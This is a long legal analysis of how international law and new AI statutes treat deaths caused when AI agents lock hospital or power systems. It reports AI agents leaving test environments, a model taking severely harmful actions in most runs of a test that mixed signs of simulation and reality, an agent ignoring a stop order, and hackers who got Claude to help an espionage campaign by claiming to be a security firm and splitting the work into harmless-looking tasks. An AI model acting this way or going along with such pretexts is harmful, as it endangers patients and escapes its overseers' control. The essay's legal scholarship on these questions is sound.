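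State A might answer that nobody can predict what an agent will do, and it would be partly right. Klaudia Klonowska, reporting on a workshop in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), notes that malware which rewrites itself is hard to foresee, and that tests often cannot give commanders much more certainty. But planners can know that an agent is unpredictable. A commander who releases one with no idea whether it will spare hospitals can foresee harm to patients, even if he cannot say which hospital it will hit.

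AI can also make harm easier to foresee. International Law Blog (2026) describes tools that model how the failure of one system affects electricity, water or telecommunications. A unit that used such a tool to plan the operation could hardly deny knowing that the laboratory depended on the network. AI also shortens planning time, which may put severe pressure on human legal review, according to the same blog.

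Speed affects the precautions that State A owes. Klonowska explains that a faster operation usually leaves fewer feasible precautions, so it may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. That reasoning fits the defence of a network under attack better than a planned offensive. The test runs that Anthropic investigated lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to check on the agent. Bobenrieth's panel thought commanders must watch for signs of unintended behaviour in a system and decide whether its use is still lawful. On that view, the unit should have been able to notice the laboratory and stop the agent, or at least unlock the system before the patient died.

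### Reviewing a system whose behaviour changes

The duty to review new weapons is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agent may write the harmful code during the operation, after the lawyers have finished their review. Reviewers cannot inspect that code in advance, but they can test how the agent behaves over many runs and restrict which systems it can reach. The agent's supplier may also update the underlying model, which could make a new review necessary.

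Tests can also miss dangerous behavior. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did such things about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. A weapons review has the same problem because reviewers would test the agent on a copy of a hospital network but need to know what it would do on a real one.

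Nayak and colleagues say that no State has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some agents may never get a legal review. American policy requires one for cyber weapons, but Bobenrieth points out that the military's law of war manual does not count every cyber capability as a weapon. An army could therefore buy a general-purpose coding agent as office software and later use it to break into networks. A sensible policy would require a review when the army first plans to use the agent that way.

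Nayak and colleagues propose a score for human control based on a State's ability to understand a system (25%), predict it (25%), override it (30%), intervene in time (10%) and audit it afterwards (10%). The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian, reaching 0.98 out of 1 for a wholly civilian one. All eleven State operations they scored fall far below 0.98. Stuxnet, for example, scores 0.44, and even their hypothetical well-governed system scores only 0.91.

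The five headings would make a useful checklist for a reviewer, but the pass mark is less convincing. It is based on the assumption that the military advantage must be 15 times the harm. The researchers acknowledge that no court has adopted this figure, and IHL sets no fixed ratio between the two. A high score would also not make an operation lawful, because a unit with perfect control over an agent could still aim it at a hospital.

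### An agent that a company tests in peacetime

Now suppose that States A and B are at peace. A company in State A tests an agent's hacking skills by telling it to break into a fictional hospital, which happens to share its name with a real one in State B. Someone has left the test environment connected to the internet. The agent finds the real hospital and locks its laboratory's computers, and the patient dies.

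The medical evidence is the same, but most of the international rules no longer apply. There is no armed conflict, so IHL does not apply and the company cannot rely on the rule of proportionality to excuse the death. The lockout is also not a use of force under the UN Charter, because the company is neither an organ of State A nor acting on its instructions. State B may therefore have no claim against State A for the operation itself, even though one of its citizens died.

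The injured state might have a claim that State A failed in its duty of due diligence, though some governments do not accept that this duty applies in cyberspace. If the agent ran on rented servers in State C while the company was based in State A, the duty would require both governments to take reasonable steps if they knew of the operation. State C might be able to have the servers switched off, and State A could order the company to stop.

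The knowledge requirement is hard to meet. In *Corfu Channel*, the court found that Albania must have known about particular mines in its waters. Since the disclosures of 2026, every government can know that agents sometimes leave their test environments, but it can know this without knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular hospital. Even the developer may find out late. Anthropic identified a January 2026 incident only in August. The Tallinn experts did not read due diligence as requiring general preventive measures, so State A probably would not breach it merely by leaving AI tests unregulated. IANS reports that Anthropic's October disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. The directive was sensible, but customary law probably did not require it.

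National law would mostly govern responsibility for the death. State B's prosecutors could investigate a negligent killing, as German prosecutors did after the Düsseldorf outage. They could ask what an informed deployer would have expected, a test similar to the one IHL applies to military planners. Before July 2026, a company might have said in good faith that it had no reason to expect an agent to attack a real hospital during an exercise. That would be harder to say for a company that repeats the experiment now, with a real hospital's name and an unchecked internet connection, because there are several published warnings against it.

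### An agent that a criminal misuses

An extortionist could tell a commercial agent that a hospital had hired him to test its security, and have the agent lock the laboratory. The hackers in the espionage campaign told Claude a similar story, that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and split their work into innocent-looking tasks.

This is the easiest version for a prosecutor. The extortionist chose the hospital and meant to disable it, and the agent was his tool. Deceiving the agent does not reduce his guilt, any more than lying to a locksmith excuses a burglar. The case would be harder if he had told the agent only to get money from companies in State B and the agent had picked the hospital. He would still have committed a computer offence under many countries' laws, but a prosecutor might have to rely on recklessness or negligence to hold him responsible for the death.

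International law is harder to apply to what one person can now do with AI agents. Anthropic says that agents with the right setup can do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. Suppose the extortionist uses many agents to disable forty hospitals, which on the American estimate might kill about twenty patients. An armed conflict with a non-State group requires the group to be organised, and a crime against humanity requires the policy of a State or an organisation. One man using software is not a group, however much damage he does. Those rules use organisation as a sign of danger because until recently only a group could do that much harm.

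#### Hackers who join a war

If a civilian supporting one side in a war launches the agent, the enemy may target him only while he takes a direct part in the hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, his act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one causal step or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.

Saito and colleagues argue that a hacktivist does not meet this test if he gives an agent a goal, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a Russian military logistics company's network, and then walks away. The harm follows from many decisions the agent makes later. The hacktivist is also not part of a team like a drone crew, because no other humans take part. By default he counts as an indirect participant, like someone who works in a weapons factory, and the enemy may not target him.

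One objection is that a civilian who lays a mine takes a direct part in hostilities even though he does not know who will step on it. Saito and colleagues reply that a mine or a worm only carries out a decision its owner has already made, while an agent decides for itself what to exploit and how. Most participants in Klonowska's workshop nevertheless compared a person who no longer controls an AI tool to someone who has planted a bomb and left. They thought such a person has stopped participating, which implies that he was participating when he launched the tool.

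The workshop's comparison seems better. The hacktivist did not choose the method, but he chose an enemy organisation and started an operation to harm it, which a factory worker does not do. Even Saito and colleagues think the default result conflicts with the rule's purpose. Their objection is stronger if the hacktivist asked only for "something that helps our side" and the agent chose the victim.

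### When no human intended the harm

In the wartime and company versions, nobody wanted to lock the laboratory. Whether that matters depends on who stands accused and under which rule.

Most writers on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter think a State breaks the ban on force only if it intends to use force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) distinguishes three versions of this view. Suppose State A sends an agent to destroy a factory in State B, but the agent spreads and kills a patient in State C.

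- If State A must intend to hit the specific target, the death in State C is not a breach.
- If it must have hostile intent towards the State it hits, there is still no breach against State C, although hitting the wrong building in State B would be one.
- If a general intent to use force is enough, State A has used force against State C.

None of these versions covers an agent that State A sends only to copy the laboratory's records but that locks the system instead. Buchan argues that Article 2(4) does not require fault. On his view, State A could be responsible for using force even though it meant only to spy.

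The main precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which officials blamed on an outdated map. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force, and supporters of the intent requirement take this as evidence that an honest mistake is not a breach. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a "blatant transgression of international law" whether or not it was deliberate, and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. These statements fit his view, but they also fit a rule against negligence, as he acknowledges, and one incident is weak evidence for either reading.

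Buchan's approach would give State B a remedy where intent is missing, and it would discourage States from deploying agents they do not understand. But it would be harsh on State A if someone else caused its agent's error. Buchan mentions that an adversary could alter the appearance of a civilian object so that an AI system mistakes it for a military one. If State B's own forces tricked State A's agent into attacking a hospital in this way, it would be strange to put the whole blame on State A. Holding State A objectively responsible for a use of force would also leave open whether State B could respond with force, because self-defence requires an armed attack.

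Individuals are harder to hold criminally responsible. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who knows that an agent sometimes attacks the wrong system is not virtually certain that it will do so in a given operation. Urs (2025), in *Introduction to the Symposium*, notes that the Prosecutor's draft policy would apply the same principles to AI cases as to any other. She reports Christine Carpenter's criticism that this does not address cases where AI leaves no human responsible. ICCBA's *OTP Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* suggested considering whether intent or knowledge might be inferred when a tool behaved consistently with its design or training, even if its exact output was unpredictable. This could help prosecute a commander who used an agent trained to seek out hospitals, but not one whose agent had usually avoided them.

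The gap is therefore widest for individuals and much narrower for States. Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty that makes a State responsible for harm from an autonomous cyber system it has authorised, whether or not a human chose the target. But the treaty would exempt a State that shows its system passed the control score and acted outside its programmed limits. Under existing law, a State cannot avoid attribution by showing that its officials exceeded their orders. The exception could therefore weaken State B's position when the agent does something nobody planned.

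### Whether deceiving an agent can be perfidy

In the case of the commander's pacemaker, the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an attacker can betray a computer's confidence. The answer could depend on how the machine works. Suppose an AI agent guards the commander's medical network, and attackers persuade it in a written exchange that they are his clinic. The agent checks their credentials, asks questions and allows the update that kills him.

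Deceiving an AI agent looks more like deceiving a sentry than fooling a program that accepts any file with the right signature, so it strengthens the majority's case that the one deceived need not be human. But the International Criminal Court's definition requires the confidence or belief of "persons", and an agent is not a person. A prosecutor would do better to show that a human, such as the officer who told the agent to admit messages from clinics, had relied on the protection of medical services.

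Anthropic's experience is a reason not to make the crime depend on what an agent believed. The company concedes that its claims in July about Claude's beliefs were too strong to base on Claude's own statements. Later tests gave weak evidence that those statements did not always match the model's internal state. A court deciding whether an agent sincerely trusted a message would face the same problem.

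The story that the hackers told Claude in 2025 was not perfidy under any interpretation. They deceived their own tool rather than an adversary, a security firm has no special protection under IHL, and nobody was killed, injured or captured.

### Whether this body of law is a good precedent

Lawyers disagree about how far rules made for human operators can govern agents. Bobenrieth's panel concluded that AI in cyber operations makes States' existing obligations more complex but may not change how the law applies. Since machines bear no legal liability, the people who use them must think about machine error earlier and more often. Klonowska likewise concludes that no qualitative differences challenge the existing rules, although some participants in her workshop wanted to revisit that conclusion as the technology changes.

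Nayak and colleagues find it straightforward to attribute operations that an AI system initiates to the State, but they call IHL structurally inadequate for such operations. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* objects that cyber norms assume actions originate in human intent. Its example is a power grid whose defences must cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds. If the substation supplies a hospital, software may have to make a decision with lethal consequences before any commander can consider it.

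In that example, the expectation test can still apply to the engineers' decision about which substations the software may disconnect. They make that decision months in advance, when they can find out which substations supply hospitals. The test works less well for an agent with a broad goal, because its designers cannot list in advance what it might do.

A more serious weakness is that the law's main threshold was already unsettled before AI agents arrived. States still disagree about whether disabling a system is an attack, and the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) describes them as reluctant to clarify the core rules. Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's series on the 2026 CyCon conference, treats the dispute as proof that technology-neutral rules do not always prevent uncertainty when technology changes. This weakness matters less for agents that kill, since States broadly agree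 about operations whose planners should expect a death, but there is little settled law to apply to agents that only disable things.

Two features of IHL would do harm if lawmakers copied them into rules for civilian AI. The first is proportionality, which sometimes allows a commander to accept the expected death of a patient in order to disable a radar. A company that tests an agent has no military advantage to weigh against the patient's life. The second is IHL's reliance on States and chains of command. A general can train, supervise and punish the members of a unit, but a developer may have thousands of customers it has never met, and an agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no supervisor.

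The method of judging foreseeable effects is easier to transfer to an AI agent. The test is what a careful person would have expected before switching the agent on, so it doesn't require proof of what happened inside the machine. It applies whether the harm came from a bomb, a worm or an agent, and whether a patient died directly or because a laboratory stopped working. IHL requires military planners to apply this test, but only national law or a new treaty could impose it on a company in peacetime.

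## How AI laws define deaths caused through digital systems

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law under which a death involving an AI system can oblige the developer to act, even in peacetime. A draft bill in the US Congress would make developers liable for some of the harm. The drafters had to make choices much like those behind the word "attack" in IHL: how closely the software must be connected with the death, how many people must die, and whether disabling a service is enough when nobody is hurt.

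The terms serve different purposes. Under IHL, planners decide beforehand whether an operation is an attack, based on the harm they should expect. California and New York law similarly requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk" before they release a model. "Serious incident" in EU law and "critical safety incident" in the two states mostly describe harm that has already happened, and they trigger a duty to report it. The federal clause concerns who pays.

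These laws have little to do with war. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and both states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The laws matter most for deaths that IHL does not cover, such as a death caused by a company's failed test.

### The European Union's "serious incident"

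Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a regulation of 2024, covers both incidents and malfunctions. Either one is "serious" if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
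- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets the definition, even if nobody intended it and whether or not a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

The word "indirectly" concerns whether secondary effects count, which IHL lawyers still argue about. In draft guidance of September 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed counting them, and treating an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm probably would not have happened without it. This is the but-for test with a civil court's standard of proof. The death of the man who bled while the laboratory was locked meets the test if doctors conclude that matched blood would probably have saved him. The Düsseldorf patient's death does not meet it, and the London death during the Synnovis outage is harder to classify because the hospital trust found only that a late blood test had contributed.

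The Act is stricter about lost functionality. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a disruption is serious under the draft guidance if it results in an imminent threat, a phrase the Act's preamble uses for threats to life or physical safety. The disruption must also be irreversible. The EU's position is therefore close to that of the Tallinn experts who counted a loss of function only if somebody had to replace parts. If technicians restored a locked-out laboratory from a backup after four days, the disruption would probably not qualify, although France would call the same lockout an attack if it happened in a war.

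Failed operations are also outside the definition. If engineers stop an agent just before it cuts off a city's power, nothing the Act lists has happened yet, whereas a foiled operation can still be an attack under IHL. A near miss alone does not require a report, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer's report on a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

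Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that keeps a power grid safe, are one of two groups of companies that have to report incidents. Under Article 73, they must inform national authorities within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will apply to few systems before then.

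An agent that breaks into a hospital's network is more likely to run on a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. The draft guidance does not cover this duty, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so a developer can apply its reading of "indirectly" only by analogy. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, which act legal lists as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the death or disruption is enough to trigger the deadline.

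### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties took effect the following January. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). An earlier text of the New York law used the term "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and replaced the term with California's two terms. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically.

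A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
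- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The foreseeability requirement resembles the "reasonably expected" test for an IHL attack. The comparison with a human crime is new. It is awkward because murder normally depends on the killer's intent, so a court would have to imagine a human with some state of mind in the model's place. The alternative criterion, a "cyberattack", avoids that difficulty for most deaths through code, but the New York Act does not define the word. If an agent locks a laboratory's database while trying to repair it, lawyers could dispute whether that was a cyberattack.

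New York's Act addresses one IHL dispute by defining property as "tangible or intangible", so deleted data can count, as it would for Germany but not for Denmark. The Act is less clear about a system that stops working without breaking. A blackout can cost businesses billions of dollars while leaving every cable intact, and a developer could argue that nobody's property was damaged or lost. There is a similar argument over New Zealand's phrase "including loss of functionality", but under the Act the answer matters only for losses above $1 billion.

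The threshold for a "critical safety incident" is much lower. The term includes loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", and death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One victim is enough in either case. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to provoke the deception.

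Any developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, has to report these incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a hospital could file a report without waiting for the developer.

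A large New York developer that reports late can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine is for failing to report and does not depend on how many people died. The Act gives victims' families no new right to sue but does not change their existing rights. The families could not obtain the report through a public-records request.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

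Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a liability regime that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls ambitious.

The words "unintended" and "against" in that description could be hard to apply. An action might be unintended by the developer, the user or both. If an extortionist orders an agent to lock a hospital's computers, he intends the action but the developer does not. "Against" raises the older problem of indirect effects. The agent acts against the hospital, and a patient dies because the hospital cannot treat him. Unless the bill covers people harmed through the immediate target, a developer could accept that it owes the hospital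 for its computers but deny that it owes the patient's family anything.

The sponsors announced the bill's outline in November, promising incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They gave no reporting deadline, and most of the measures would start only after 18 months. A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

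The table compares the four texts. "Not established" marks points that neither the sponsors' announcement nor the account by Hashim and colleagues settles.

| Choice | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Draft SAFE AI Act, liability clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal words | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | "Materially contribute" for catastrophic risk; "causing" for loss of control | Same as California | Not established |
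| Deaths needed | One | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries for catastrophic risk; one death or injury for loss of control | Same as California | Not established |
| Lost functionality without injury | Counts if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Only through the $1 billion property threshold, and disputed even then | Same as California | Not established |
| Intent or human comparator | Neither | Comparator for autonomous conduct that is not a cyberattack | Same as California | The action must be unintended |
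| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems; developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers, under other parts of the bill |
| When | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach under the code for general-purpose models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not established |
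| Status in December 2026 | In force for general-purpose models; main high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Discussion draft |

### One death in a laboratory

Suppose that, in peacetime, a logistics company tells a commercial AI agent to clear a backlog of orders. The agent gains access to a hospital laboratory's system, locks it and continues despite an instruction to stop. A patient dies that night, and doctors conclude that matched blood would have saved him. Assume that the agent runs on a model large enough for every law to apply and that each law covers its developer.

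In the EU this is a serious incident because the agent's actions led to a death, even though they did so indirectly. The developer has ten days to report it, or five if the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach. If the patient had survived unharmed, the lockout would probably not have been a serious incident, because technicians could reverse it.

In California and New York, one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, but it can be a critical safety incident if the developer or user had lost control of the model. An agent ignoring an instruction to stop is good evidence of lost control. The case would be less clear if nobody had tried to stop the agent and it had chosen a bad way to reach its goal, because the New York Act does not define loss of control either. The developer might also argue that the surgeon's decision caused the death, and the Act expressly lets a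 large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. That argument may help in a later lawsuit, but it is a poor reason not to report, since a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report.

The timing of the duty is a bigger weakness. Suppose the developer learns of the lockout at 10 p.m. and the patient dies at 4 a.m. A loss of control is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, so the 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply before then. Once the first patient has died, the developer must warn the authorities about the danger to other patients. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". In this case, the narrowing would remove the duty to warn during the only hours when a warning could save the first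 patient.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the developer would probably be liable to the hospital, since neither the developer nor the logistics company wanted the laboratory locked. Whether the family could also recover damages depends on how the clause treats indirect victims.

The answers differ if an extortionist ordered the lockout and the agent obeyed. The EU definition probably still applies, because it covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction. The California and New York laws would not require a report, because nobody lost control of the model, nobody stole its weights and only one person died. The federal clause might not apply either, because the user intended the lockout. California, New York and the federal sponsors are mainly trying to regulate models that act on their own, and they leave the extortionist to the criminal law.

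### Sixty deaths in a blackout

In the second case, an agent working without supervision switches off a regional power grid for three days in winter. It damages no equipment. Sixty people die, some because their home ventilators stop and others from cold.

The EU developer has ten days to report, the same as for one death. The two-day deadline for infrastructure may not apply, because engineers reversed the disruption by switching the grid back on. If the agent had burnt out transformers and killed nobody, the developer might have had to report within two days. It is strange that damaged equipment could require a faster report than sixty deaths, although a prudent developer would not wait for the deadline.

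Under the California and New York laws, the deaths in this case are harm from a catastrophic risk if the danger was foreseeable, because more than fifty people died in one incident after an unsupervised cyberattack. The phrase "materially contribute" makes causation easier to prove than a strict but-for test would, so a finding like the one in London might be enough for each victim. The states use this looser wording where the law requires many victims, but they use the stricter word "causing" where one victim is enough.

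Human supervision could change the result. If a hacker approves each of the agent's steps and the same sixty people die, the case falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because the model had meaningful human oversight, did not evade anyone's control, and did not help with any of the listed weapons. Many cases will fall between these two. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people stepped in only a few times during each intrusion, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was meaningful oversight.

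The death count may also be uncertain. After the winter storm and blackouts of February 2021, Texas's health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm, while a press estimate based on excess deaths was about 700. Both are well above 50, but a smaller blackout could easily have a certified count of 30 and an excess-death estimate of 80. Neither state's definition specifies which kind of count to use. The EU definition avoids the problem because one well-documented death is enough.

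The SAFE AI clause would apply to sixty deaths as it would to one, apart from the size of the damages. The government's powers would differ, since an agent that had just shut down a grid would be an obvious candidate for an emergency order.

### How many deaths a law should require

The first argument for a low threshold is that deaths from failed services are spread across many sites. On the American estimate, ransomware causes about one death for every two hospitals it hits. At that rate, an agent would have to disable more than a hundred hospitals to cause more than fifty deaths on average, and its developer could then argue that each hospital was a separate incident. IHL lawyers accept that a State may add up related incidents when it claims self-defence. The two state laws have no such rule, and their requirement of a "single incident" suggests that related incidents should be counted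 separately.

Counting the deaths also takes a long time. A hospital trust took a year to announce that the Synnovis outage had contributed to one death. A developer with 72 hours to report can know that its agent has locked a laboratory, but it will rarely know how many patients died as a result. Early reports of single deaths also help later developers foresee the danger, though New York will limit this benefit because the information it publishes from 2028 will be anonymised and aggregated.

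However, a law that covers every death an AI system "indirectly" led to could produce more reports than anyone can read. Hospitals use AI for scans, notes and scheduling, and a lawyer can link many deaths to one of these uses. Companies might report everything to be safe, and a report about a runaway agent could go unread among thousands about mistyped notes. DLA Piper notes broad industry criticism that many of the Act's terms are undefined or vague, which makes over-reporting more likely. Other laws also cover single deaths, including negligence law, medical-device rules and homicide law.

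A high death threshold is easier to justify when the legal consequence of meeting it is severe. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill by the AI developer Anthropic, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. In a commentary, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the consultant Neely (2026) praises the bill for setting a test that courts can enforce, and adds that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable.

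Critics objected that the bill would protect developers from stronger action. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its emergency power without a numerical threshold. The government could therefore act on a credible threat to one hospital, but developers would find it harder to predict when the power applied.

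The threshold of fifty deaths is arbitrary. California's bill used more than 100 deaths before legislators halved the figure, as an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly shows, and New York's threshold was also lowered from 100. A fixed threshold also puts similar dangers in different legal categories. The two power cuts from the discussion of proportionality each cause ten deaths on average. One has a 10% chance of killing 100 ventilator patients together, which a regulator could reasonably call a material risk of more than fifty deaths. The other gives each of 500 patients a separate 2% risk of dying and will almost never kill more than twenty, so only the first could be a catastrophic risk.

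The threshold for reporting can be lower than the threshold for blocking a model. Withdrawing a model can cut off millions of users, including hospitals, so it is reasonable to require a danger to many people first. A report takes a developer a few hours, so one death is a sensible threshold, though it would be better to require the report as soon as the developer should expect a death. IHL already requires military planners to make this kind of judgment, and a developer that discovers its agent inside a working hospital's laboratory has much less to predict.
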